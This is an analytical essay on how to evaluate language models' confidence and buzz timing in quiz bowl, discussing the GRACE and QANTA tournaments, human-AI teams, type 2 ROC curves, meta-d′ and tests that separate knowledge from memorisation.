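A team could mute an agent before a game or after any tossup and its bonus. A muted agent still made suggestions on bonus questions, so teams could do without its buzz timing and still use its knowledge.

An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted agents up to 30% more on difficult topics such as music and spatial reasoning, and tended to let them play on literature and military history, where the agents did well.

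Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points per game than they would have if they had never muted their agents. The ninth, a strong human team, muted its agents too readily and lost correct buzzes they would have made. The other eight achieved 79% of the gain available to an imaginary team that knew every question and every agent's behaviour in advance.

These estimates cover tossup points only. A correct tossup also earns a bonus question worth up to 30 points, so muting an agent that would have been right loses more points than the estimates include. The estimates also depend on whether human teammates would have answered correctly if the agent had not buzzed first with a wrong answer. We don't know, because they could no longer buzz after its mistake. Gor and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that removing an early wrong answer is a gain in any case.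 That is usually true, although a human teammate might have made the same mistake.

Gor and colleagues' figures for the timing of muting are partly inconsistent. They report that 18% of muting decisions came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions, and that muting overall came an average of 3.4 questions too early. But the early decisions would add only about 1.8 questions to the overall average, and the late decisions would reduce it further.

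### How muting and buzzing order affect the error rates

Muting lowers the agents' combined error rate because it stops the less accurate ones from buzzing again. If two agents each buzzed ten times in a game, one with an error rate of 20% and the other with 60%, together they would be expected to get 8 of 20 buzzes wrong, or 40%. If their team muted the worse agent after five buzzes, the expected total would fall to 5 errors in 15 buzzes, or 33%. The agents' error rate without muting would therefore probably have been higher than the published 29.4%.

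Buzzing order can skew comparisons of accuracy in people's favor. After one player answers wrongly, the opponent can wait for easier clues, so second buzzes should be more accurate than first ones. If machines usually buzz first, people get more of these easier chances to answer.

In a hypothetical set of 100 tossups, a machine buzzes first on 80 and a person on 20. Each is wrong on 30% of those first buzzes. After each error, the other player answers and is wrong one time in six.

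| | First buzzes wrong | Second buzzes wrong | All buzzes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 of 20 | 4 of 24 | 10 of 44 (23%) |
| Machine | 24 of 80 | 1 of 6 | 25 of 86 (29%) |

The person seems more careful, although the two are equally accurate in each situation. The gap is more than half as large as the one in the 2025 tournaments, where people answered before any agent had buzzed on only 17.9% of tossups. Gor and colleagues don't separate first and second buzzes when they compare people with agents, so it's impossible to tell from their error rates alone how much of the difference comes from judgement.

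A tester should report first buzzes separately and record when muted agents would have buzzed. Comparing those would-be buzzes with the actual ones would show how much muting changed the error rate.

Team results are also harder to interpret because teams took turns choosing their agents in a draft. At the in-person event, the lowest-scoring team chose first in each round, which made matches fairer but tended to pair weaker players with the agents that teams thought best. A mixed team's score therefore can't be used to rank either its people or its agents.

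When two models buzz at the same token, which QANTA says happens often, its 2026 leaderboard gives precedence to the cheaper one. This rewards efficiency, but a model can lose the tie even if its answer is right and the cheaper model's is wrong.

### The June 2026 tournaments

QANTA scheduled its next tournaments for June 27, 2026, at the University of Maryland, and June 28, online. The format announced in QANTA's *Human Teams* would allow a more direct comparison than in 2025, because people playing alone and computers playing alone could compete against mixed pairs.

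A search in early October 2026 found no published results for the human players from either day, and no quiz-bowl match between people and a frontier model released in 2026.

Das and Provath report a 71.1% win rate for their 2026 entry, but this figure comes from the contest's official evaluation, not live play. The entry also used GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model. The published live results therefore cover only models from 2025 and earlier, so we can't tell from them whether the best human teams would still beat the strongest models.

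## Measuring knowledge and timing separately

Suppose two systems each play 100 tossups without an opponent. System X buzzes on all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System Y buzzes on 52 and gets 44 right and 8 wrong. If a correct buzz earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, both systems score 400.

The tester then makes both systems answer every tossup after the giveaway. X gets 90 right and Y gets 50. In the table, each total is assumed to include every tossup that the system answered correctly during play.

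| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Points scored | 400 | 400 |
| Right answers at the end | 90 | 50 |
| Attainable points | 900 | 500 |
| Share captured | 44% | 80% |
| Lost by not scoring on answers it had by the end | 300 | 60 |
| Lost through wrong buzzes | 200 | 40 |

X can answer far more questions than Y but loses over half of them by buzzing too soon, which the two totals don't show. X's developers should work on its timing, while Y's would gain more from a better guesser.

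The share captured depends partly on knowledge, so the tester needs a baseline for each system. A simple one is to wait for the giveaway and then answer every question, which takes no judgement. X would score 850 points this way, or 94% of its attainable total, and Y would score 250, or 50%. X's actual timing was much worse than this baseline, and Y's was much better. Against an opponent, both baselines would fall because the opponent would often answer first.

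### Forcing a guess at every prefix

Testing a system only at the end of a question shows whether it can answer, but not how early it could have done so. To measure that, the tester needs to force a guess at every prefix, and should collect these guesses before telling the system that it may wait. Kumaran and colleagues collected their models' forced answers first so that the option to decline could not affect the confidence they measured.

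The prompt must also rule out empty answers. If it allows "None", as one of GRACE's prompts did, a cautious model may answer "None" when its best guess would have been right, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

A correct forced guess can reflect very little knowledge. The neural network that recognised "turbulence" from one sentence gave that answer a score of only about 1%, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a buzzer would probably have withheld it. Lucky guesses are also more likely when few answers are possible. One GRACE tossup asks for a decade and opens with a coup in Iraq, so a player who has never heard of the coup still has a fair chance of guessing the 1940s. Counting only stable correct guesses removes some of this luck.

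If the model itself decides when to buzz, the tester can compare its decisions with the confidence it reported in the forced round. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to their models' decisions to decline. Adapted to buzzing, and without their extra term for question difficulty, it is

P(buzz) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − T)/τ)),

where c is confidence, T is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to buzz or wait, and τ shows how loosely the model follows that threshold. With T at 80% and τ at 0.05, a model buzzes 88% of the time when it is 90% confident and 12% of the time when it is 70% confident. With τ at 0.3, the figures are 58% and 42%. The second model may have excellent confidence estimates, but it hardly uses them.

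### Keeping the guesser and changing the buzzer

Rodriguez and colleagues compared four buzzers that all used the same neural network's guesses, so differences in knowledge cannot explain the differences between them. The first column below shows how often each trained buzzer correctly chose whether to buzz or wait at a given step.

| Buzzer | Correct decisions | Expected wins | Share of the oracle's wins |
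|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | – | 1.3% | 3% |
| Standard neural network | 84.0% | 27.2% | 54% |
| Recurrent neural network | 84.9% | 30.2% | 60% |
| Oracle | 100% | 50.2% | 100% |

The recurrent network won 29 percentage points more than the fixed threshold because it buzzed at better moments. It fell 20 points short of the oracle, and some of that loss is unavoidable because a real buzzer has to estimate whether a guess is right. The remaining 50 points, from the oracle to 100%, are due to the guesser, which would have to be right from the first word of every question to win them. A better guesser could therefore have helped this system more than a better buzzer.

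The gap between the first two rows is weaker evidence for trained buzzers than it appears. The fixed threshold had a quiz-bowl score of −9.98, which cannot be the system's own points per question because a wrong buzz loses only 5. The score is probably the margin over a human opponent. If so, a system that never buzzed would have lost by only about 6 points per question to opponents who were right 60% of the time. The fixed threshold did worse than that, so another threshold on the same confidence scores would have done better.

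The oracle's 50.2% is also hard to reconcile with the expected wins of 27.6% that the same paper reports for a recurrent guesser with an oracle on development questions. The two figures may come from different questions, but the difference is so large that these four rows are safe to compare only with one another.

The recurrent buzzer got almost 85% of its decisions right but scored −1.01, because buzzing early with a wrong guess hurts the score far more than buzzing late with a right one. For example, a tossup might have 20 prefixes, with a guess that is wrong for the first 12 and right from the 13th on. One buzzer mistakenly waits at prefixes 13 to 15, then buzzes at 16 and gains 10 points. Another mistakenly signals "buzz" at prefixes 4 to 6, so it buzzes at 4 and loses 5 points. Both are 85% accurate, because each makes three mistakes in 20 decisions.

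Even the oracle led its human opponents by only 2.19 points per question, because people often answered before the guesser was right. Imperfect timing therefore reduced the recurrent buzzer's margin by 3.2 points per question. That figure is probably too high, since Rodriguez and colleagues assumed that the human would always answer correctly after the machine's wrong buzz. Under that assumption, a wrong buzz reduces the margin by 15 points, compared with 11 if the opponent is right 60% of the time.

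A tester can test two language models the same way by storing their guesses and confidence, then applying one type of buzzer to both. The tester needs to tune the buzzer's confidence threshold separately for each model on practice tossups, because one model's guesses at 90% confidence may be right no more often than the other's at 70%. If the models still differ widely after tuning, the difference comes from their guesses or their confidence estimates, and forced-guess accuracy will help show which.

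### Buzzing when right and buzzing when wrong

Buzz precision is a poor measure of judgement because it rises with knowledge. Suppose two systems each buzz on 60% of their right guesses and 10% of their wrong ones. If the first is right on 80% of its guesses, its precision is 96%. If the second is right on 20%, its precision is 60%, even though both systems buzz at the same rates on right and wrong guesses. The tester should therefore report the two buzz rates themselves.

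Sung and colleagues used these rates to compare people with models. They calculated the human rates from GRACE's survey, in which the 15 players also said after every clue whether they would buzz, because players in live matches reveal a guess only when they buzz. For each number of clues, the researchers calculated the share of each player's right guesses on which the player would buzz, and the same share for wrong guesses. They then averaged each share within the stronger and the weaker half of the group.

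For most of the question, both halves would buzz on a larger share of their right guesses than any model. People were also usually less likely than the models to buzz on a wrong guess, and GPT-4 was the most likely. Where both differences hold, moving a model's threshold cannot close the gap, because a lower threshold would make the model buzz on more of its wrong guesses as well as more of its right ones.

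The sample is too small to give precise rates. Each half contains seven or eight people, so one unusual player can move a half's average by 12 to 14 percentage points. Sung and colleagues mention one participant whose wrong buzzes rose sharply near the end of the question. The figures for the first clues are the least reliable, because a player who was right on only three tossups after the first clue must have a buzz rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

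Dividing by the number of right guesses controls for how many answers each side had found, but not for how well the clues supported them. If a model is right on 12 tossups after two clues and a person is right on only 4, several of the model's extra answers may be hunches, which it should not buzz on until it gets more clues.

The payoffs also differed. The researchers tuned the models' thresholds for expected wins, but the survey scored people on a sliding scale. A correct buzz after a fifth of the clues earned 16 points, so people had more reason to buzz early than in a normal match. This could have raised their buzz rate on right guesses, but it should also have raised it on wrong ones. The stakes were low in any case, with a $5 bonus for the top scorer and a raffle open to everyone who finished.

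Sung and colleagues also use accuracy to argue that the models' problem was poor calibration, not a lack of knowledge. For most of the question, the top models guessed right more often than all but the best quarter of the survey players, yet most human teams had a better balance of correct and wrong buzzes. But the human accuracy figures come from individuals and the buzzes from teams, and a team usually knows more than a single member. The conditional buzz rates are better evidence because the same people made both the guesses and the buzz decisions.

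### The type 2 ROC curve

Psychologists call the ability to judge one's own answers metacognition, and *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews ways to measure it. Naming the answer is a type 1 task, and judging whether that answer is right is a type 2 task. High confidence in a right answer is a type 2 hit, and high confidence in a wrong one is a type 2 false alarm. If a system's confidence counts as high when it passes the buzz threshold, the type 2 hit rate is the share of right guesses on which the system buzzes, and the type 2 false alarm rate is the share of wrong guesses on which it buzzes.

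One threshold gives one pair of rates. To see how the system would behave at every threshold, the tester plots all the pairs as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Suppose a model makes ten right and ten wrong guesses:

| Confidence | Right guesses | Wrong guesses | Hit rate at this threshold | False alarm rate at this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 60% | 3 | 3 | 90% | 40% |
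| 30% | 1 | 6 | 100% | 100% |

The area under straight lines joining these points, starting from zero, is 82.5%. This area is the AUROC, the measure Del and colleagues used to compare sources of confidence.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* offers a simpler version for a single yes-or-no judgement. The 2026 paper asks a model a question, then asks whether the model knows the answer, and counts a "yes" after a right answer as a hit. Researchers often combine the hit rate with the rate of "yes" after wrong answers into one number, type 2 d′, by converting each rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution and subtracting the second from the first. Fleming and Lau advise against this because it assumes that confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers. That assumption usually fails, and the result then changes with the threshold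 for answering "yes". The whole curve is a better measure if the tester has stored graded confidence.

### Why the curve depends on accuracy

Fleming and Lau also report a problem with the area under the curve. Galvin and colleagues showed mathematically in *Type 2 tasks in the theory of signal detectability* (2003) that the area depends on how well the player performs the task itself.

The theory is simplest for a choice between two answers, such as Frodo and Bilbo. Each question gives the player some evidence, which varies around one average when the answer is Frodo and another when it is Bilbo. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is d′. The tester calculates it as

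d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is how often the player says "Bilbo" when the answer is Bilbo, F is how often the player says "Bilbo" when it is Frodo, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. If H is 84% and F is 16%, d′ is 2.

Now imagine an ideal player who favours neither answer and bases confidence on all the evidence behind the choice. The theory gives these results:

| d′ | Correct answers | Area under the type 2 curve |
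|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 66% |
| 2 | 84% | 80% |
| 3 | 93% | 90% |

This player uses the evidence perfectly in every row, yet the area rises from 66% to 90% as the task gets easier. So a strong model may have a larger area than a weak one only because it is more accurate.

Maniscalco and Lau designed meta-d′ to deal with this in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (2012). Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal player would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Suppose a model's answers give a d′ of 2, but its type 2 area is 66%. An ideal player would produce that area with a d′ of 1, so the model's meta-d′ is 1, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, called the M-ratio, is 0.5. Fleming and Lau would read this as a loss of half the available evidence between the answer and the confidence rating. In practice, a program estimates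 meta-d′ from the full set of ratings instead of from the area alone.

It is still unclear how well such corrections work. Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on six sets of human data in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and found that many depended strongly on task performance. For most measures, scores also agreed poorly when the same people took the test again.

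Rahnev's work also shows how much data these measures need. To imitate slightly worse metacognition, Rahnev altered 2% of the ratings, lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones. The measures fell by about one standard deviation on average with 400 answers, which is barely noticeable in a single test, and by only a third of a standard deviation with 50.

### Meta-d′ and language models

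In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied meta-d′ to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each estimate used 10,000 or 20,000 answers.

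M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models' confidence reflected only part of the evidence behind their answers. When a model changed tasks, its type 2 area mostly rose or fell with its accuracy, even where its M-ratio stayed about the same. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on the positive-or-negative task, but a smaller type 2 area because it was less accurate.

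The same researchers also told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. In most cases the models became more reluctant to give that answer, and GPT-5 did so in every comparison, but stated payoffs had little effect on the small open models that Moon tested. GPT-5 shifted in the right direction, but the experiment does not show whether the shift was the right size for the risk.

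Meta-d′ is much harder to justify for a tossup, where the model can name anything. Servajean and Servajean write that researchers can apply it to open-ended questions by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options, but warn that its assumptions may then fail. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that the measure has no proper meaning for such questions because the model never makes the two-way choice that d′ describes. The tester then has to calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge.

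Cacioli's argument is convincing, and it overturns some of his earlier results. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites M-ratios computed on TriviaQA, an open-ended question set, as evidence that models' metacognition varies by subject. A later version of Cacioli's paper (July 2026) drops the M-ratio and finds variation by subject with another measure.

That measure is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

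information share = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a guess is right before the tester sees its confidence. I is how much that uncertainty falls once the tester sees it. If half of 100 guesses are right, H is 1 bit. If the 50 high-confidence guesses are right 80% of the time and the 50 low-confidence ones 20% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits. I is therefore 0.28 bits, and the information share is 28%.

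Cacioli applied this to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using token probabilities as confidence. Gemma-2 was the most accurate on TriviaQA, at 63%, but had the lowest information share, 15%. Llama-3-Base was the least accurate, at 48%, and had the highest share, 30%. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rose by 26 points for Llama-3-Base and 17 for Gemma-2, though Gemma-2 was still more accurate, at 80% against 74%. A points total would reflect Gemma-2's greater knowledge, while the gain from dropping doubtful answers shows how useful each model's confidence was.

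The ordinary type 2 area ranked the four models in the same order, so a tester loses little by using the simpler measure. Dividing by H may not make the information share independent of accuracy either.

Marking errors caused more trouble in this study than the choice of measure. An automatic marker had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, often because the right name was inside a longer sentence. An earlier version of the paper therefore reported that ranking the models by how informative their confidence was exactly reversed their ranking by accuracy. After Cacioli corrected the marking, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its information share fell from first to third. The reverse order disappeared completely on a second set of questions.

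### Adapting these measures to tossups

Fleming and Lau's methods assume that all the questions are about equally hard, but the clues in a tossup become easier by design. Suppose a model is right on 10% of its early guesses and 90% of an equal number of late ones, and always reports 10% confidence early and 90% late. If the tester pools all the guesses, the type 2 area is 90%, which looks excellent, but at any single prefix it is 50%, no better than chance. The model's confidence depends only on how late it guesses. Testers should therefore calculate the area separately for each prefix.

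The pyramidal order also lets a tester compare systems at equal accuracy. GPT-4o was right on 54% of GRACE tossups after the last clue. If a newer model reaches 54% halfway through, the tester can compare the two models' areas at those points. Any difference then can't come from one model being right more often, although it may arise because the models have been given different clues. With GRACE's 243 tossups, the margin of error on each area would be about ±6 percentage points, so only a large difference would mean much.

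Stated confidence can also be too coarse. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of how the design of a confidence scale affects models, Cacioli reports that over 78% of the ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers. A curve built from such ratings has very few points, and the tester can't choose a threshold between them. Averaging several samples or using token probabilities gives a finer scale.

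### A reporting procedure

1. Turn the buzzer off and record a guess and a confidence at every prefix. Check a sample of the marking by hand for each system, since an error that affects one model more than another can reverse a ranking.
2. Report accuracy at each prefix.
3. Calculate the points for an oracle buzzer that waits for a stable right guess, and for a rule that answers everything at the end. Use the same payoffs and opponent as in the real test.
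4. Run the actual buzzer on the stored guesses. Give its points as a share of the oracle's, and list separately the points it lost through wrong buzzes and through right answers it never scored.
5. Apply the same type of buzzer to every system, with the threshold tuned separately for each on practice tossups.
6. At each prefix, report how often the buzzer would buzz on right guesses and on wrong ones. Include guesses after the first buzz, then repeat the calculation without them for comparison with people.
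7. Report the type 2 area at a few fixed prefixes with the accuracy beside it, and compare systems where their accuracy is similar. Use meta-d′ only in a separate test with two answer options.
8. Estimate margins of error by resampling whole tossups.

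## What the buzz cannot tell apart

Two explanations can fit the same buzz even when the tester has recorded the model's guess and confidence for every prefix of the question. Choosing between them usually takes another experiment.

### Low confidence or caution

A system that answers only at the giveaway may have been unsure until then, or it may have waited for more certainty than the points justified. We can't tell which from its stated confidence, because a system can state one level of confidence and act on another.

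The tester can find out what confidence the system acts on by changing the penalty at the last prefix, where waiting has no value. If a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses L, answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above L / (10 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 10 points and 80% for a penalty of 40. A system that answers at a penalty of 10 but not at 40 is acting as if its confidence were between 50% and 80%. If it states a confidence of 65%, low confidence explains its silence at 40, but if it states 95%, it is being cautious. With a penalty of zero, a guess can't lose points, so silence can't come from low confidence.

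GPT-4o has shown something close to this. Moon reports that when Kumaran and colleagues told it to answer if its confidence exceeded 10%, it declined 47% of questions. The questions had four options, so even a blind guess would have been right about a quarter of the time.

Changing the penalty reveals little about a system that ignores it. The small open models in Moon's tests mostly did ignore it, and reacted to the wording of the prompt instead. Even with no scoring rule in the prompt, adding the line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 4% to 54%. With that line and a 50% threshold, one model, OLMo 3, declined 483 of 500 questions. When it had to answer those 483, it was right 32% of the time, which is below the threshold, so declining them was correct on average. But it also withheld about 155 right answers. A tester who saw only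 the totals could have mistaken a blanket refusal for good judgement.

### Knowledge or a memorised question

An early correct buzz can come from knowing the subject or from having seen the question. If a search for leaked questions is inconclusive, the tester can keep the answer and change the clue. For example, the tester could reword the *Magic Flute* clue about a dying wish to say that someone in the work asks for wine as a last request, or replace it with a clue about a work that opened in a suburban Viennese theatre about two months before its composer died.

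A model that has memorised the sentence should fail on both the reworded clue and the new one. A model that learned the fact about the wine from an old question should still answer correctly from the reworded clue but may fail on the new one. Only a model that knows the opera well should answer correctly from the original clue and both alternatives, provided the new clue is about as obscure as the old one.

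Rewording can also make a clue harder for a model that has never seen the question. Sung and colleagues found that models did best on clues with concrete names, such as the titles of Irish songs or a protein called TRF2 in a question on telomeres. They did worse on descriptions, such as those of Maurice Ravel's music or Jewish birth ceremonies. Replacing a name with a description will therefore lower a model's performance even if it hasn't memorised the question, so the reworded clue should keep any names from the original.

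The tester should also reword some unpublished tossups as a control. Suppose rewording lowers a model's accuracy after the first clue from 60% to 30% on published tossups and from 40% to 35% on unpublished ones. Rewording alone seems to account for about 5 points of the 30-point drop on published tossups, so most of the other 25 probably reflect memorised text.

The same doubt applies to human players. Someone who has practised on thousands of old questions may connect a stock clue with its answer without having heard the opera or read the book. Questions with new clues test for this in people too.

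### The model's judgement or the tester's

In the GRACE matches, the organisers chose the confidence threshold at which each model buzzed. A trained buzzer can take over even more of the decision about when to buzz. If a guesser is usually wrong in the first half of a tossup and usually right in the last quarter, a buzzer that only counts words can time its buzzes fairly well without any information about what the guesser knows.

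A tester can measure what the model's confidence adds by building a second buzzer that ignores it and instead uses the position in the question, the subject and how often other models are right at the same point. If the buzzer that uses the model's confidence scores no better than this one, the test has not shown self-knowledge, because the model's confidence may only reflect how hard the question is for everyone.

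Moon made a similar comparison by training OLMo 3 to decline questions it would probably get wrong. The trained model chose which questions to decline better than a rule based on their surface features, but no better than a rule based on other models' accuracy or a copy of OLMo 3 trained on another model's record of right and wrong answers. Moon concludes that OLMo 3 had learned which questions are difficult rather than which ones it could answer itself. Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, did slightly better when trained on its own record than on another model's, though this result comes from a single training run and 500 questions.

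General difficulty is an especially useful signal in a tossup because the clues get easier in a predictable order. A system that has only learned to give low confidence to early clues will look sensible on most questions. Evaluators should examine the questions where the system knows an obscure opening clue or doesn't know a famous giveaway, because its confidence should depart from the usual pattern there.

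Training can also make a model well calibrated without giving it any self-knowledge. Moon trained OLMo 3 to state its confidence more accurately, and two of the three resulting versions stated 29% for about 99% of their answers. Across the three, the average Brier score improved by 0.30 because the original model had nearly always claimed to be certain. But the training had mostly taught the model its average accuracy, and the new confidence figures were far worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the signal they were supposed to copy.

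### Not knowing or not finding the answer

When a forced guess is wrong, the model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but fail to connect it with the clue. The premiere clue about *The Magic Flute* depends on two facts, that Schikaneder wrote the libretto and that he played Papageno, and the tester can ask for each one directly. If the model gives both facts but still misses the clue, it failed to connect them with the clue.

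The tester can also give the model the same prefix again and let it reason for longer. Suppose a model is right on 30% of first clues when it answers at once and on 45% when it can reason at length. Then at least 15 percentage points of its errors came from answering too quickly. The tester still can't attribute all of the remaining 55% to ignorance, since the model might find more answers with even more reasoning. This check matters most for clues that need several steps of reasoning.

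A third method is to show the model a few candidates and ask it to pick one. Psychologists have long used recognition in this way to test people who cannot recall an answer. With four options, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest will be right on

k + (1 − k)/4

of them. A score of 55% therefore implies that it knew about 40%. The wrong options have to be plausible, such as other operas by Mozart, or the model can choose by elimination.

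Results with extra time belong in a separate column from scores under the ordinary limit, because they may include answers the model could not have given in a match. Human players get no extra time, since the moderator keeps reading and an opponent may buzz.

### Knowing now or expecting to know soon

A quiz-bowl player has a few seconds to answer after buzzing and may buzz before the name comes to mind, predicting that they will remember it in time. The player hears no more of the question after buzzing, so the buzz position still shows how much text was enough to answer, but it doesn't show whether the player already had the answer when they buzzed.

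Lynne Reder, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied this kind of prediction in game-show experiments, the first of which she published in 1987. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, summarise the main finding that people could decide whether they were likely to know the answer to a general-knowledge question much faster than they could begin saying it. Their decisions were generally accurate, but experimenters could mislead them by first making pairs of words from the question familiar.

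In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) trained people on arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some of them many times. On each trial, people had less than 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and working it out. They chose accurately unless a new problem looked like one they had practised, in which case they often felt that they knew an answer they had never learned.

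Paynter and colleagues repeated the experiment while recording electrical activity from the scalp. Half the problems used an invented operation called "sharp", in which 24 # 16 equals 90. People who chose to retrieve the answer from memory then had two seconds to type it, and those who chose to calculate had 25. A correct answer in time earned 50 points by retrieval and 5 by calculation, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

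These payoffs made it sensible to try retrieval even when it was unlikely to succeed. If calculation always worked, retrieval would be the better choice whenever its chance of success was above 10%. People's retrieval attempts were right between 20% and 45% of the time, depending on the stage of the experiment, so their low accuracy is not evidence of overconfidence. The recordings differed between successful retrievals and calculations from about 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared, well before anyone typed an answer. This comparison covered only 19 of the 35 participants, because nine never retrieved an answer in time and technical problems ruled out another seven.

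A 1997 experiment by Schunn and colleagues, described in Spehn and Reder's *The Unconscious Feeling of Knowing* (2000), separated familiarity with a problem from knowledge of its answer. People saw certain problems often and chose each time whether to retrieve the answer or calculate it, but on five trials out of seven they had no chance to answer the problem or study its solution. They chose retrieval no less often for these problems than for others they had seen equally often, which suggests that the early feeling of knowing did not depend on a trace of the answer in memory. Their choices followed how often they had seen the problem, while their accuracy and speed followed how often they had seen the answer.

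Asher Koriat, another psychologist, gives more weight to what comes to mind during the search, including fragments of wrong answers. In Koriat's account, familiarity first determines whether people keep searching, and the fragments affect the feeling of knowing a little later. Spehn and Reder reply that familiarity alone can commit a person to retrieving the answer. Quiz-bowl players listen for many seconds before they buzz, so both familiarity and fragments could affect them. Experiments with deadlines under a second can't show which influence is stronger.

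Asking players whether they had the answer when they buzzed may not help. In another of Reder's experiments, people judged whether statements about a story were plausible. For one group, the story had given the answer directly in 80% of cases, and for the other group in 20%. Response times showed that the groups came to use different strategies, but people reported no awareness of the strategies or the percentages.

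A better method is to record how long each player takes to start answering and to count silences separately from wrong names. The rules treat both as wrong buzzes, but a player who buzzes and then says nothing wrongly expected to recall the name, while one who confidently says "Don Giovanni" recalled a name and wrongly believed it was correct. The tester can also ask players to type their answers immediately after a random sample of buzzes.

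Most machine tests reverse this order: the system produces a guess, then decides whether to buzz. A tester can copy the human order by asking the model whether it knows the answer before asking for the answer. Moon compared the two approaches by counting the right answers each would have discarded if it had declined as many questions as the model itself did. For every 100 questions declined, judging a finished answer would have discarded about 7 fewer right answers than the model's own decisions did, and asking in advance about 6 more, though the margin of error on the second figure just includes zero. Both differences changed a good deal when Moon handled changes in the model's answers differently, so they are only weak evidence that a model judges an answer better once it has one.

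Reder's work also suggests a check for false familiarity in machines. Before the tossup, the tester can give the model an unrelated passage that contains the names from a clue but not the answer. If the model's confidence then rises while its accuracy stays the same, the confidence partly reflects recognition of the names.

### Questions that never come up in quiz bowl

Every proper tossup has one short answer that is easy by the end. A player who waits long enough will usually be able to answer, so waiting nearly always means that the player expects to know the answer later. A player is never right to stay silent to the end on the grounds that the question has no answer.

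A tester can include tossups about things that don't exist, such as an opera by an invented composer. No clue can fit a real work, or an early buzz could be reasonable. Suppose a test contains 80 ordinary tossups and 20 invented ones, with 10 points for a right answer and a 5-point penalty for a wrong one, even after the last word. Two systems each answer all the ordinary tossups at the end and get 68 right, so both score 620 on them. The invented tossups separate the two systems, because one answers them all and loses 100 points while the other stays silent. The tester should also watch for systems that start withholding right answers once told that some questions are invented.

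Most tests that reward "I don't know" do not cover this case either. Moon used short factual questions that all had accepted answers, so declining meant only that the model couldn't find one. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 3, and declining scored 0. All 12 versions of the four open models scored below zero, from −1.08 to −0.23 points per question, so they would have done better by declining every question. A larger model, OLMo 2 32B, scored above zero. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) uses questions that have no answer. Moon presents it as a test of a different ability, and a model that does well on one kind of test may not do well on the other.

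A long answer, such as a summary of the causes of a war, may contain nine true statements and one false one, so a single confidence for the whole answer would be a poor guide to whether any one of them is true. The system also has to decide which statements to leave out, a choice that doesn't arise when the answer is a name.

Question editors remove disputed matters, which is right for a competition because the moderator has to rule on each answer. But in GRACE, models were worst calibrated on questions with several plausible answers, so this editing also removes some of the cases in which their confidence is least reliable. Outside the game, a system may need to answer that experts disagree, which a moderator would mark wrong.

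### Whether good judgement carries over to other tasks

The nearest available comparison is with quiz bowl's bonus questions, where nobody has to decide when to buzz. Gor and colleagues found that when people and their computer agents disagreed on these questions, following the agents' stated confidence led to the right answer hardly more often than chance. On a question about the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent made an arithmetic mistake and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%.

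Questions that produce disagreement are harder than average, so confidence may have worked better on the rest. The agents also came from different developers, and 93% confidence from one agent need not mean the same as 93% from another. Gor and colleagues do not say whether the agents with the best-timed buzzes also gave the most reliable confidence on bonus questions, a comparison that would test transfer directly.

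Moon found that transfer failed even between much more similar tasks. When the prompt contained only a probability and a scoring rule, versions of Tulu 3, another small open model, scored between 0.30 and 0.51 on the scale from 0 (ignoring the rule) to 1 (following it). When Moon added a real question and the model's own answer, the scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.05. Two other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to a stated probability when the prompt included a real question. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed how often they declined questions by only about 3 percentage points.

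Training a model to decline doubtful questions did not make it do so reliably. One version of OLMo 3 trained this way answered only 1% of them at a 75% threshold, but more than 93% after Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. In the same tests, an adjustment tuned on one set of trivia questions worked badly on another set. Testers therefore have little reason to assume, without a new check, that a threshold or habit learned on tossups will work on anything else.

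A system whose confidence simply rises with each clue or turn would do well on tossups, because each new clue is true, relevant and easier than the last. It would do badly in conversation, where information also arrives in stages but a user may repeat a point, change the subject or correct an earlier mistake. To detect such a system, the tester can replace a clue with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, which should leave confidence about the same.

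Step-by-step medical diagnosis is even less like quiz bowl. A doctor chooses which test to order next, while a quiz-bowl player cannot choose the next clue. The patient may have two diseases or none, the next result may be normal, and waiting may be dangerous. The two kinds of error can also do very different amounts of harm, depending on the disease. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE's use beyond question answering remains unexplored, so its results are not evidence that a system would stop testing and name a disease at the right time.

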